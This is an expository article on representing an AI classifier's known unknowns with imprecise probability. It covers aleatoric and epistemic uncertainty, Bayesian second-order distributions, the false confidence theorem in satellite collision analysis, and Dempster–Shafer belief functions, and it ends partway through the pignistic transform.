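# Representing an AI system's known unknowns with belief functions, credal sets and lower previsions

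## What it means for a system to represent its own ignorance

Imprecise probability is a family of methods for stating uncertainty that give an event a lower and an upper probability instead of one number. Statisticians and philosophers developed most of the theory between the 1960s and the 1990s for cases where the evidence is too thin to support an exact figure. Machine learning has the same problem, because a trained model can be uncertain either because the world is random or because it was trained on too little data, and a single probability does not show which.

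Suppose two programs that classify medical scans each give the same scan a 50% probability of being malignant. The well-informed classifier was trained on thousands of similar scans, about half of which turned out to be malignant. The uninformed classifier was trained on no scans of this kind, and its 50% is merely what its formula yields for unfamiliar input. A doctor sees the same number from both, but she should treat them differently. More training scans would hardly change the well-informed classifier's figure, so she needs another kind of test, perhaps a biopsy. The uninformed classifier's figure gives her no information about the patient. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a model that receives a request it cannot handle should in effect answer "I don't know". To give that answer here, the uninformed classifier would need an output that distinguishes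 it from the well-informed one.

Some vocabulary is necessary first. The outcome space is the list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is correct. For the scan classifier the list has three entries: benign, malignant and artefact, where "artefact" means that the suspicious patch is a flaw in the image. An event is any set of answers, so "not malignant" is the event that contains benign and artefact. A probability distribution gives every answer a number between 0 and 1, with a total of 1, and the probability of an event is the sum over its members. A gamble attaches a payoff or a cost to each answer, and its expected value is the average of those amounts, weighted by probability:

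$$E(f) = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega) f(\omega)$$

Suppose the well-informed classifier gives probabilities of 0.5 to malignant, 0.4 to benign and 0.1 to artefact. Suppose also that sending the patient home carries a loss of 100 if the growth is malignant, 0 if it is benign, and 5 if it is an artefact and the scan has to be repeated. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 50.5.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

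Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, which more data would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) illustrates the difference with two examples. People cannot say how a fair coin will land, however much they know about it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but can look it up in a dictionary.

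In a classifier, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty arise in different places. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, draws a plane with two clouds of training examples, one for each class. Aleatoric uncertainty is high where the clouds overlap, because similar cases there have belonged to different classes. Epistemic uncertainty is high far from both clouds, because there are no examples nearby. The well-informed classifier's scan lies in the overlap, and the uninformed classifier's scan lies in the empty region. We can't rely on a network to give a probability even as cautious as 50% in that region. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce examples of overconfident predictions, including one in which EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, gave "stone wall" a probability of 87.63%.

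The source of the uncertainty matters if the doctor can postpone the decision or pass the scan to a specialist, and it matters to the engineer choosing which new scans to collect. It may not matter if the doctor must act at once on the classifier's output alone. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by probability distributions and revise them as data come in, often make this argument.

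Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is set up. Suppose a certain shadow on an image indicates malignancy in half of the patients who have it, and a blood test would separate the two groups. For a model that receives only images, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the blood test is added as a second input, much of that uncertainty becomes reducible, though the model then needs more data to learn from both inputs. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accordingly treats the distinction as a decision about where to stop refining a model, not as a property of the world.

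Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that respectable definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other even in a toy case. Suppose a learner has narrowed the probability that a scan is malignant to two candidates, 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then maximal if measured by how much the remaining candidates disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were hard to separate in practice, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across methods that included deep ensembles (several networks trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement serves as the epistemic score). Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two terms are too few for all the quantities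 that researchers attach to them. They would start from the decision at hand and its losses, define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and then ask how much new data would reduce it.

These objections are serious for anyone who wants to split total uncertainty into two scores and trust each of them. The two classifiers still differ, because having thousands of scans to learn from is a different state of knowledge from having none, whatever the right measure of that difference is.

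The usual test of stated probabilities is little help in identifying an uninformed classifier. That test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about half of the scans given a 50% probability of malignancy should prove malignant. Raw outputs often fail this test, so engineers fit a correction that maps the model's scores to better probabilities. But calibration requires a record of similar cases with known answers, which the uninformed classifier lacks. It is also a property of groups, not of individual cases. A program that ignores the image and gives every patient the clinic's overall malignancy rate is perfectly calibrated there but useless to each patient. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case, not on average.

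### Lower and upper probability

A single distribution can fail to distinguish the two classifiers because averaging hides the difference between them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a coin. The probability of heads is 1/2 if the coin is certainly fair, and it also averages to 1/2 if every possible bias is equally probable. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom they quote, called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge". A second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions, preserves the difference until someone averages it, and defenders of ordinary probability base much of their case on this.

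Imprecise probability takes another way out and reports only what the evidence settles. In the treatment of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), a coin known to be fair gets the single value 0.5 for heads, and a coin of wholly unknown bias gets the interval from 0 to 1. The lower probability of an event $A$, written $\underline{P}(A)$, is the smallest probability that the evidence allows, and the upper probability $\overline{P}(A)$ is the largest. Each fixes the other:

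$$\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$$

For "malignant", the well-informed classifier would output lower and upper probabilities of about 0.5, and the uninformed classifier would output 0 and 1. A classifier with data from about two dozen similar scans might output 0.3 and 0.7. Bounds on expected values widen in the same way, so if nothing is known about the scan, the expected loss from sending the patient home can be anywhere from 0 to 100. A vacuous representation expresses complete ignorance by assigning lower probability 0 and upper probability 1 to every event that is neither certain nor impossible.

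Denœux points out a problem with the principle of indifference, under which an uninformed classifier spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The result depends on how finely someone has divided the list of answers. With two answers, benign and malignant, the principle gives malignant a probability of 1/2. If artefact is added as a third answer, malignant falls to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the patient. The vacuous interval for malignant is 0 to 1 on either list.

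The width of the interval, $\overline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(A)$, is a natural candidate for a measure of ignorance, and it is always zero for a single precise distribution. It is not a reliable measure of how much evidence there is, because the interval can also be wide when the evidence conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the amount of evidence from its balance in 1921, and how well intervals capture the amount is still an open question.

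Three representations yield such pairs of numbers. A belief function is built from a mass function, which distributes probability over sets of answers, so some probability can be assigned to "malignant or artefact" without being divided between the two. The belief function gives the lower probability of an event by adding up the masses of all the sets contained in it. A credal set contains the probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out, and the lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any of them gives it. A lower prevision is the highest price an agent is willing to pay for a gamble, which equals the gamble's lowest expected value over a credal set.

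### Answers missing from the list

All three representations presuppose a list of possible answers. Here, "known unknowns" means a system's ignorance about which answer on the list is correct. Dietterich (2017) uses the phrase similarly in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, applying it to uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and uses "unknown unknowns" for whatever the computer's models leave out.

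Suppose a technician feeds the classifier a clean scan of the wrong organ, so that none of its three answers is correct. Even a vacuous output, which expresses complete ignorance about which answer is correct, gives lower probability 1 to the event "benign, malignant or artefact", so it can't represent the possibility that all three are wrong. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses the term "ontological" for doubt about whether the variables and categories are adequate, and distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty about quantities inside them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman raise the same difficulty with a coin toss that can come out "invalid" under a new rule, and add that in some real classification problems old classes disappear and new ones emerge.

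A longer list helps, but Dietterich gives two reasons why no model is complete. First, nobody can list everything that affects an outcome. In his example, a car will start only if, among countless other conditions, there is no potato in the tail pipe. Second, even if someone could list everything, a model that complex would need an enormous amount of training data. It is common to add a catch-all entry, as in Denœux's example of a road-scene classifier with the classes pedestrian, vehicle and "anything else". Such an entry makes the scan of the wrong organ a known unknown, at least formally, but the classifier still needs some basis for assigning probability to that entry, and examples of "anything else" are by their nature hard to collect.

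The list of possibilities must also be detailed enough to make use of the evidence. The statistician Glenn Shafer, who named this list the "frame of discernment", uses Sherlock Holmes as an example. If the evidence suggests an inside job, the list must distinguish insiders from outsiders; otherwise that evidence can't be used (Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*). People choose the level of detail before doing any mathematics.

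### How the theories arose

Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be compared. The first of the three modern theories came out of statistics. Fisher had tried to derive probabilities for an unknown parameter from data without assuming any probabilities beforehand, and Arthur Dempster continued that work in the 1960s. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, started from an ordinary probability measure on one space and linked each of its points to a set of points in another. This gives events in the second space upper and lower probabilities instead of single values. He also gave a rule for combining sources of information.

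Shafer took Dempster's course at Harvard in the spring of 1971 and spent that summer studying Dempster's articles. He found the usual laws of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief, and he thought Dempster's calculus could handle non-statistical evidence, such as testimony. He renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and published his book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* in 1976.

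Credal sets come from the philosophy of Isaac Levi, who set out his view in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and at length in the book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). The statistician I. J. Good had already allowed that most subjective probabilities are known only to within an interval, and readers usually take him to mean that an exact number exists in the mind but is hard to get at. Levi went further, saying in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* that refusing to name a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence would not warrant one. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) then built a full statistical theory, drawing on earlier work by Bruno de Finetti and others on the prices of bets, and did most to establish the name "imprecise probability".

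Every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some credal set, so mathematically one could regard Shafer's theory as a special case of Levi's. The theories differ in how they use these representations.

If the image and a laboratory report point to different diagnoses, Dempster's rule combines them by discarding the conflict and rescaling what remains, and its critics dispute whether the result can be trusted. When a new test result comes in, one can update a credal set by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in it, but the interval for "malignant" sometimes widens whatever the result. People disagree about whether that is a flaw or correctly reflects what is known. It is also unclear whether a classifier that starts from the vacuous interval can ever learn enough to narrow it. An interval from 0.3 to 0.7 may not tell the doctor whether to operate or wait, so she needs a further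 rule for choosing, and there are several. Checking such a forecast against the facts is also a problem, since no record of outcomes could contradict an interval from 0 to 1. All of these questions rest on an older dispute about whether one probability distribution, properly used, could have distinguished the two classifiers from the start.

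## The view that one probability distribution is enough

Bayesians hold that a single probability distribution can represent an AI system's known unknowns. In their view, it seems uninformative only if one looks at its prediction for the next case and ignores the rest of the distribution. This is the standard position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes subjective probability and its accompanying decision theory as "by far the dominant theory of practical rationality of our day".

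### How fast a probability moves

Take a coin of unknown bias θ, where θ is its long-run frequency of heads. A second-order distribution spreads probability over the possible values of θ. Statisticians often pick one from the Beta family, because the arithmetic is easy. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and after h heads and t tails it turns into Beta(a + h, b + t). The probability of heads on the next toss is then

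$$P(\text{heads} \mid h, t) = \frac{a+h}{a+b+h+t}$$

so a and b act like heads and tails that the learner has already seen. Beta(1,1) is flat and treats every bias alike. Beta(500,500) is a narrow peak around 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 against 0.29 for the flat one.

The flat distribution Beta(1,1) and the peaked distribution Beta(500,500) both give heads a probability of 1/2 before any toss. After ten heads in a row, the first probability rises to 11/12, or about 0.92, and the second to 510/1010, or about 0.505. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, writes the same rule as a weighted average of the observed frequency and the starting probability, where the starting probability has weight λ/(n + λ) after n tosses. For a Beta(a,b) distribution, λ equals a + b, so it is 2 for the flat distribution and 1,000 for the peaked one. For the Bayesian, this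 difference in λ represents the difference between ignorance and knowledge.

An ordinary distribution over sequences of tosses separates the two states of knowledge even before any data arrive. Beta(1,1) gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/3, while Beta(500,500) gives almost exactly 1/4. In the scan example, the well-informed classifier is roughly in the position of Beta(500,500) and the uninformed one in that of Beta(1,1). Ten new malignant cases would barely change the first classifier's probability but would change the second's a lot.

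The difference also affects what people should do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* imagines Alice and Bob, who both put the chance of rain at 80%, though only Alice has read a good weather report. Bob should read the report before he leaves the house, because doing so takes little effort and may well change his mind, whereas Alice would have to work hard to learn anything more. Ordinary expected-value reasoning gives this advice without using probability intervals.

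### Second-order distributions in neural networks

A Bayesian neural network applies the idea to a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight, whereas the Bayesian version keeps a joint probability distribution over all the weights w, given the training data D. Each setting of the weights produces its own probabilities for a scan x, so a distribution over weights amounts to a second-order distribution over predictions. Modern networks have far too many weights to compute the distribution over them exactly, so engineers approximate it, for instance by drawing a limited sample of settings. A deep ensemble is a rougher substitute, in which engineers train perhaps five networks from different random starting weights and treat each trained network as one draw. The networks tend to agree where training examples are plentiful, because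 they were all fitted to the same cases, but they may disagree where examples are scarce.

Mutual information turns that disagreement into a number:

$$\underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_{w}\,p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Here y is the answer, the averages are over the distribution of w given D, and H is entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, which is 1 bit for an even chance between two answers and 0 for certainty. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions. If two networks both give "malignant" a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit, the aleatoric part is 1 bit, and the epistemic part is zero. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit,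 but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the epistemic part is 0.53. For the coin, the epistemic part is 0.28 bits under Beta(1,1) and less than 0.001 under Beta(500,500).

Mutual information measures how much one would expect to learn about the next outcome from being told the true value of θ or w. This is useful, but it doesn't measure how little evidence one has. In the toy case of Kirchhof and colleagues, where only the probabilities 0 and 1 remain as candidates, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit if the two are equally likely. Deep ensembles have a further practical problem, because five similar networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake and all give the same confident prediction for the scan of the wrong organ. The approach is also limited in principle, because a distribution over the weights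 of one network design doesn't cover doubt about the design. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the usual claim that more data removes a learner's ignorance depends on an unstated assumption that the chosen family of models contains the right one.

### The betting argument

So far the Bayesian has shown that one distribution can represent ignorance, but not that a rational agent must have one. Bruno de Finetti used bets to argue for this stronger claim in 1937.

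In two-sided betting, an agent names one price for a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise, and she must buy the ticket at any lower price and sell it at any higher one. Suppose she knows little about a scan and cautiously names 0.3 for "malignant" and 0.3 for "not malignant". An opponent buys both tickets from her at 0.31 each. She collects 0.62, has to pay out 1 whatever the biopsy shows, and so loses 0.38 for certain. If her prices had added up to more than 1, the opponent would have sold her both tickets instead. De Finetti proved that an agent avoids a sure loss of this kind only if her prices obey the axioms of probability. Bradley explains a similar argument that an agent can incur a sure loss over time unless she updates on new evidence by conditional probability.

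The weak point in de Finetti's argument is the requirement that the agent sell at the same price at which she would buy. Following Peter Walley, Bradley drops this requirement and lets her quote separate buying and selling prices. With a lower probability of 0.3 and an upper probability of 0.7 for each ticket, she would pay at most 0.6 for the pair and sell it for no less than 1.4, so no opponent can profit for certain. Bayesians reply that real decisions don't allow abstention, since a doctor must either operate or wait. Adam Elga adds that an agent free to decline every bet may turn down two that together guarantee a profit. But having to choose between operating and waiting doesn't require the doctor to name one price at which she would take either side of any bet. De Finetti's theorem is correct, but its conclusion is only as compelling as the rule that the agent must buy and sell at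 the same price.

### Where the prior comes from

Coherence also leaves the starting distribution almost entirely open. Bradley describes a coherent agent who gives each of two tosses a 50% chance of heads, but who becomes nearly certain that the second will land tails after seeing the first land heads. Ruling her out requires another principle, and the traditional candidate is the principle of indifference. Its flaw is that the probabilities it assigns depend on how finely someone divides the list of answers and, for continuous quantities, on which quantity they choose to describe.

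Bradley uses a standard example from Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres, and nothing else is known about their sizes. Indifference over side length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next box has a side of at most 1 metre. Such a box has faces of at most 1 square metre, and faces can be up to 4 square metres, so indifference over area gives 1/4. Indifference over volume, which can be up to 8 cubic metres, gives 1/8. The answers differ because a flat distribution does not stay flat when the quantity is squared. If the side length L has the constant density 1/2 between 0 and 2, then the area F = L² has density $1/(4\sqrt{F})$, which is highest near zero.

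The same problem arises with the coin. After ten heads, someone indifferent between all biases gives an eleventh head probability 11/12. Someone indifferent between all possible sequences of tosses gives it probability 1/2 because, as Rudolf Carnap noted, the tosses are independent on that assumption, so earlier ones give no information about later ones. A flat distribution over θ², the chance of two heads running, gives the first toss a 2/3 probability of heads.

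One response, which Bradley attributes to Jon Williamson, is that the evidence determines the basic quantity. If someone describes the factory in terms of side length, we should be indifferent over side length. The answer then depends on how the informant phrased the description. Many Bayesians instead give up the demand for a unique starting point and let people begin from different priors, expecting the data to bring them together, which often happens. After ten heads, someone who started with a flat prior over θ² gives heads on the next toss a probability of 12/13, close to the 11/12 of someone who started with a flat prior over θ. This is a good answer for the well-informed classifier, but the uninformed one has no data to outweigh its prior.

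A third Bayesian reply is to stop looking for a prior that expresses ignorance. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) that supposedly neutral priors lead to conclusions that are too strong, and that adding real prior information usually weakens them. His example is a sociologist who found a pattern in survey data linking parents' attractiveness to the sex of their children. A flat prior makes an enormous effect as likely as a tiny one, so an analyst who uses it will take the pattern at face value, whereas anyone who knows how little human sex ratios vary would discount it heavily. Adding prior information is sound advice where such knowledge exists.

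### The false confidence theorem

In *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) instead criticize additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1. Under this rule, any belief withheld from a proposition goes to its negation.

Suppose that data X depend on an unknown parameter with true value θ in a continuous space, and that some method converts each data set into an additive probability distribution $\mathrm{Bel}_X$ over that space, with a bounded density. Then for any θ, and any α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set A of positive size (positive Lebesgue measure) that does not contain θ and for which

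$$P_{X \mid \theta}\big(\mathrm{Bel}_X(A) \ge 1-\alpha\big) \ge p$$

For example, with α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, some false proposition receives a probability of at least 99% in at least 99% of repeated data sets. The result applies to Bayesian posteriors with any prior, if the density condition holds. It applies to beliefs about the chance of malignancy, which can take any value between 0 and 1, but not directly to a short list of labels such as "benign" and "malignant".

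The theorem sounds more alarming than it is once the proof is clear. The proof takes a tiny region around the true value and lets A be everything outside it. Because the density is bounded, a small enough region gets hardly any probability, so A gets nearly all of it. A LessWrong commenter compares this to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would reasonably have been nearly sure that the bullet would land outside that circle. Ryan Martin, one of the theorem's discoverers, concedes in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2019) that the mere existence of such propositions "may not be a serious concern". The important question is whether people care about any of them.

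Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found the worst cases of false confidence in non-linear functions of several parameters. In one simulation they estimated the ratio of two averages, 0.1 and 0.01, from 100 noisy measurements of each. The true ratio was 10, but in more than 80% of data sets the posterior gave the range from 6 to 14 a probability of 5% or less. That range is not trivially small. However, the noise in the estimated denominator was ten times the denominator, so the data contained almost no information about the ratio. A Bayesian who wanted the posterior to reflect this would have chosen a better prior than the default one.

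Satellites provide the case with real stakes. Operators estimate how far apart two objects will be at their closest approach, and compute the probability that the distance is less than the objects' combined radius R. In a simplified version the error is normal with standard deviation σ in each of two directions, and the prior is flat. The density of the displacement is then nowhere higher than $1/(2\pi\sigma^2)$, and a collision requires the displacement to fall in a circle of area $\pi R^2$, so

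$$P(\text{collision}) \le \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If σ is ten times R, the probability of a collision is at most 0.5%, so the analyst must be at least 99.5% sure that the satellites are safe, even if her best estimate puts them on a direct hit. Operators typically manoeuvre when the probability reaches 1 in 10,000, so once σ exceeds about 71 times R, no measurement can trigger a manoeuvre. Worse tracking makes the satellites look safer, an effect engineers call probability dilution.

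### What the critics answer

Several critics deny that anything has gone wrong. Two objects in a vast space rarely collide, so someone who knows almost nothing about their positions should think a collision unlikely. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, written for NASA's collision-avoidance programme, compare the satellites to two cars somewhere in a large car park, which are probably not side by side. They admit that a diluted probability does not show that the satellites are safe. They argue for acting on it anyway because manoeuvres carry their own risks, such as stuck thrusters, so operators should have positive evidence of danger before moving a spacecraft.

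A more cautious rule can also flag far more encounters. Balch and his co-authors suggested treating an encounter as safe only if the regions of uncertainty around the two objects do not overlap. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) applied a version of this rule to NASA's records from October 2018 to December 2023. For spacecraft at 600 to 800 kilometres, it would have flagged about 75 to 90 encounters per craft per year, against one or two under the usual threshold. A milder rule, which uses the highest collision probability that any size of error could produce, would have added only about one a year. The extra alerts therefore count against the non-overlap rule more than against the criticism that the standard probability creates false confidence. Hejduk is himself a co-author of *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*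 (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025), which makes that criticism and turns to the miss distance instead.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of the Bayesian calculation but think probability can still work. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior, but it is constructed so that its intervals contain the true value at their stated rate. In one example the true distance was 1.99 and the combined radius 2.00, so the satellites would just touch. From a measured distance of 5 with σ = 2.5, the Bayesian 90% interval ran from 2.01 to 9.57 and excluded a collision, while the confidence distribution gave an interval from 0 to 8.63 and assigned 22% confidence to a collision. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that the theorem also applies to confidence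 distributions. If the true distance is 2, the false claim that it is either below 1.5 or above 2.5 tends to receive high confidence. They concede that satellite operators never ask about that claim, and that the method works for judging whether the satellites will collide.

The theorem fixes the truth and lets the data vary, so the satellite example shows how the method performs when a collision is coming. The best Bayesian answer is that an operator has the data and wants to know how often encounters like this one end in a collision. If her prior matches the real frequency of close approaches, her probabilities will be right on average over many encounters, and a 0.5% risk will mean a collision about once in 200 times. Martin agrees in *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real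 and belong to the model. The flat prior in the satellite calculation doesn't meet that condition, and neither does the prior an uninformed classifier starts from.

According to Martin, without such a prior one can either identify the affected propositions case by case or give up additivity and allow "collision" and "no collision" both to have little support. He adds that giving up additivity is not enough, because some non-additive beliefs are also subject to false confidence.

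## Belief functions and probability assigned to sets of answers

A belief function keeps most of ordinary probability but drops the requirement of additivity. It still distributes a total of 1, but the shares go to sets of answers, such as "malignant or artefact", and need not be divided among the answers in each set.

### From masses to intervals

Let Ω be the full list of answers. A mass function m gives each subset A of Ω a number m(A) between 0 and 1, with nothing for the empty set and a total of 1:

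$$m(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad \sum_{A \subseteq \Omega} m(A) = 1$$

Denœux (2026), in *Evidential Machine Learning*, reads m(A) as the probability that the evidence supports exactly A and nothing more specific. The belief in an event is the total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside it. Its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it at all:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B) = 1 - \mathrm{Bel}(\text{not } A)$$

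Suppose the scan classifier puts mass 0.5 on {benign}, 0.3 on {malignant, artefact} and 0.2 on all three answers together.

| Event | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| malignant | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| artefact | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| benign or malignant | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| benign or artefact | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| malignant or artefact | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| any of the three | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

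The interval for benign is 0.5 to 0.7, and the interval for malignant is 0 to 0.5. The mass of 0.3 counts against benign, so the plausibility of benign is 0.7. The mass of 0.2 does not count for or against any answer. A set's mass is not its probability, since "benign or malignant" has a mass of 0 although benign alone has 0.5.

If all the mass is on single answers, belief and plausibility are equal and form an ordinary probability distribution. If all of it is on Ω, the belief function is vacuous. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, argues that only the vacuous function fits total ignorance. Suppose three sealed papers, labelled A, B and C, each contain a proposition. Exactly one proposition is true, and you have no idea what any of them is. By symmetry, each deserves the same degree of belief, α. You also have no reason to believe "A or B" more than C,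 so "A or B" deserves α too. But belief in A and belief in B both count towards "A or B", so it must have at least 2α, which is possible only if α is 0. No probability distribution can meet these conditions, because symmetry would give each paper 1/3, and "A or B" would then have 2/3 instead of the required 1/3.

One can also work backwards from beliefs to masses. The formula is called Möbius inversion:

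$$m(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A \setminus B|}\, \mathrm{Bel}(B)$$

Here |A∖B| is the number of answers in A that are not in B. The alternating signs subtract what the smaller sets contribute, then correct for subtracting some of it twice. For the whole list in the scan example, this gives the correct mass, 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) + (0.5 + 0 + 0) = 0.2. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, cite Shafer's proof that on a finite list every belief function comes from exactly one mass function, so each determines the other.

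The inversion also reveals lower probabilities that no belief function can produce. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl (1990) considers three answers when we know only that none has a probability above 1/2. Each single answer then has lower probability 0, and each pair has lower probability 1/2. Inversion gives each of the three pairs a mass of 1/2, which leaves 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 for the whole list, but masses cannot be negative. Pearl admits that people seldom know bounds like these. He is more troubled by a common case in medicine, where an expert knows how often a symptom appears with and without a disease, but not how common the disease is. This knowledge can also imply bounds that no belief function can express. Pearl considers this a major shortcoming because so much expert knowledge consists of if-then rules.

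Mass functions can also become too large. A list of n answers has 2ⁿ subsets, so a mass function may need up to 2ⁿ numbers (2ⁿ − 1 if the empty set gets no mass). That is up to 7 numbers for the scan classifier, 1,023 for ten answers and about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand. Designers usually allow mass on only a few kinds of set. The networks Denœux describes assign mass only to single answers and the whole list, so they need only n + 1 numbers but cannot assign mass to "malignant or artefact".

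### Where the masses come from

Dempster obtained his lower and upper probabilities from a multivalued mapping, which links each point of an ordinary probability space to a set of answers to some other question. Suppose an old scan has the letter B pencilled on it, and nobody knows which technician wrote it. Half of the clinic's technicians used B for "benign", 30% used it for "bring back", which they wrote on any scan that was not benign, and 20% used it for a shelf in the archive. These three habits have ordinary probabilities, and the mapping links them to the sets {benign}, {malignant, artefact} and {benign, malignant, artefact}. The sets therefore have masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the table.

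The example is a variant of the "randomly coded message" that Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, uses as a standard case for comparing real evidence. It assumes that the letter doesn't indicate who wrote it. If the shelf-markers wrote B on nearly every scan and the others wrote it rarely, a B would make a shelf-marker more likely, and 20% would be too low. Shafer avoids this by having one person choose the message while another draws the code at random, independently of the message.

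In modern terms, the letter defines a random set. Picking a technician at random yields a set of diagnoses rather than a single diagnosis. Bel(A) is the probability that this set lies inside A, and Pl(A) is the probability that it overlaps A. *Quantification of Prediction Uncertainty using Random Fuzzy Sets* (Denœux, 2026) uses this definition to extend belief functions to quantities with infinitely many possible values, such as a tumour's diameter, where the masses can't be listed in a table.

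Shafer's simplest case is a witness who may be unreliable. Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time. If she is reliable, a tree fell; otherwise, her statement gives him no information. So he puts mass 0.9 on "fell" and 0.1 on "fell or did not fall". His belief that a tree fell is 0.9, and his belief that none did is 0, not 0.1, because doubt about Betty's reliability is not evidence that no tree fell.

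The same reasoning applies to a source that itself supplies a mass function. Discounting multiplies every mass by β, the degree of belief that the source is reliable, and moves what is left over to the whole list:

$$m^{\beta}(A) = \beta\, m(A) \;\text{ for } A \neq \Omega, \qquad m^{\beta}(\Omega) = \beta\, m(\Omega) + 1 - \beta$$

If the doctor trusts the scan classifier to degree β = 0.9, its masses become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.28. The interval for benign widens from 0.5–0.7 to 0.45–0.73, and that for malignant from 0–0.5 to 0–0.55. At β = 0 the output is vacuous. Denœux also describes contextual discounting, in which β depends on the true answer. One system that looks for lymphoma on two kinds of scan learned β values for CT images of 0.975 for tumour and 0.863 for background.

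Discounting treats an unreliable source as uninformative, which is not always right. If a source states the opposite of the truth, its evidence for A is evidence for "not A", and Smets gives a separate rule that moves the mass from A to "not A". A classifier that systematically mistakes artefacts for tumours is closer to this kind of source than to an uninformative one, and discounting alone will not correct its output.

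### Holding beliefs and betting on them

Smets built his transferable belief model to justify belief functions without assuming any underlying probability for the answers. In his example, a witness you trust to degree 0.7 says a murderer is a man, and beforehand you found a man and a woman equally believable. A Bayesian calculates the probability that the killer is a man as 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Smets gives "man" a belief of 0.7 and "woman" a belief of 0. In his view, the extra 0.15 would be relevant only if someone had picked the killer at random from a population that was half male. If there are two male suspects, Phil and Tom, and Phil is later cleared, the 0.7 transfers to Tom, which is why the model is called transferable.

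A detective may still have to act, and Smets accepts the Bayesian argument that coherent action requires a probability distribution. He denies that the distribution has to represent what the detective believes. People hold beliefs at what he calls the credal level, as belief functions, and convert them into probabilities at the pignistic level only when a decision is due (*pignus* is Latin for a wager). The pignistic transform splits each mass equally among the members of its set:

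$$\mathrm{BetP}(\omega) = \sum_{A \ni \omega} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

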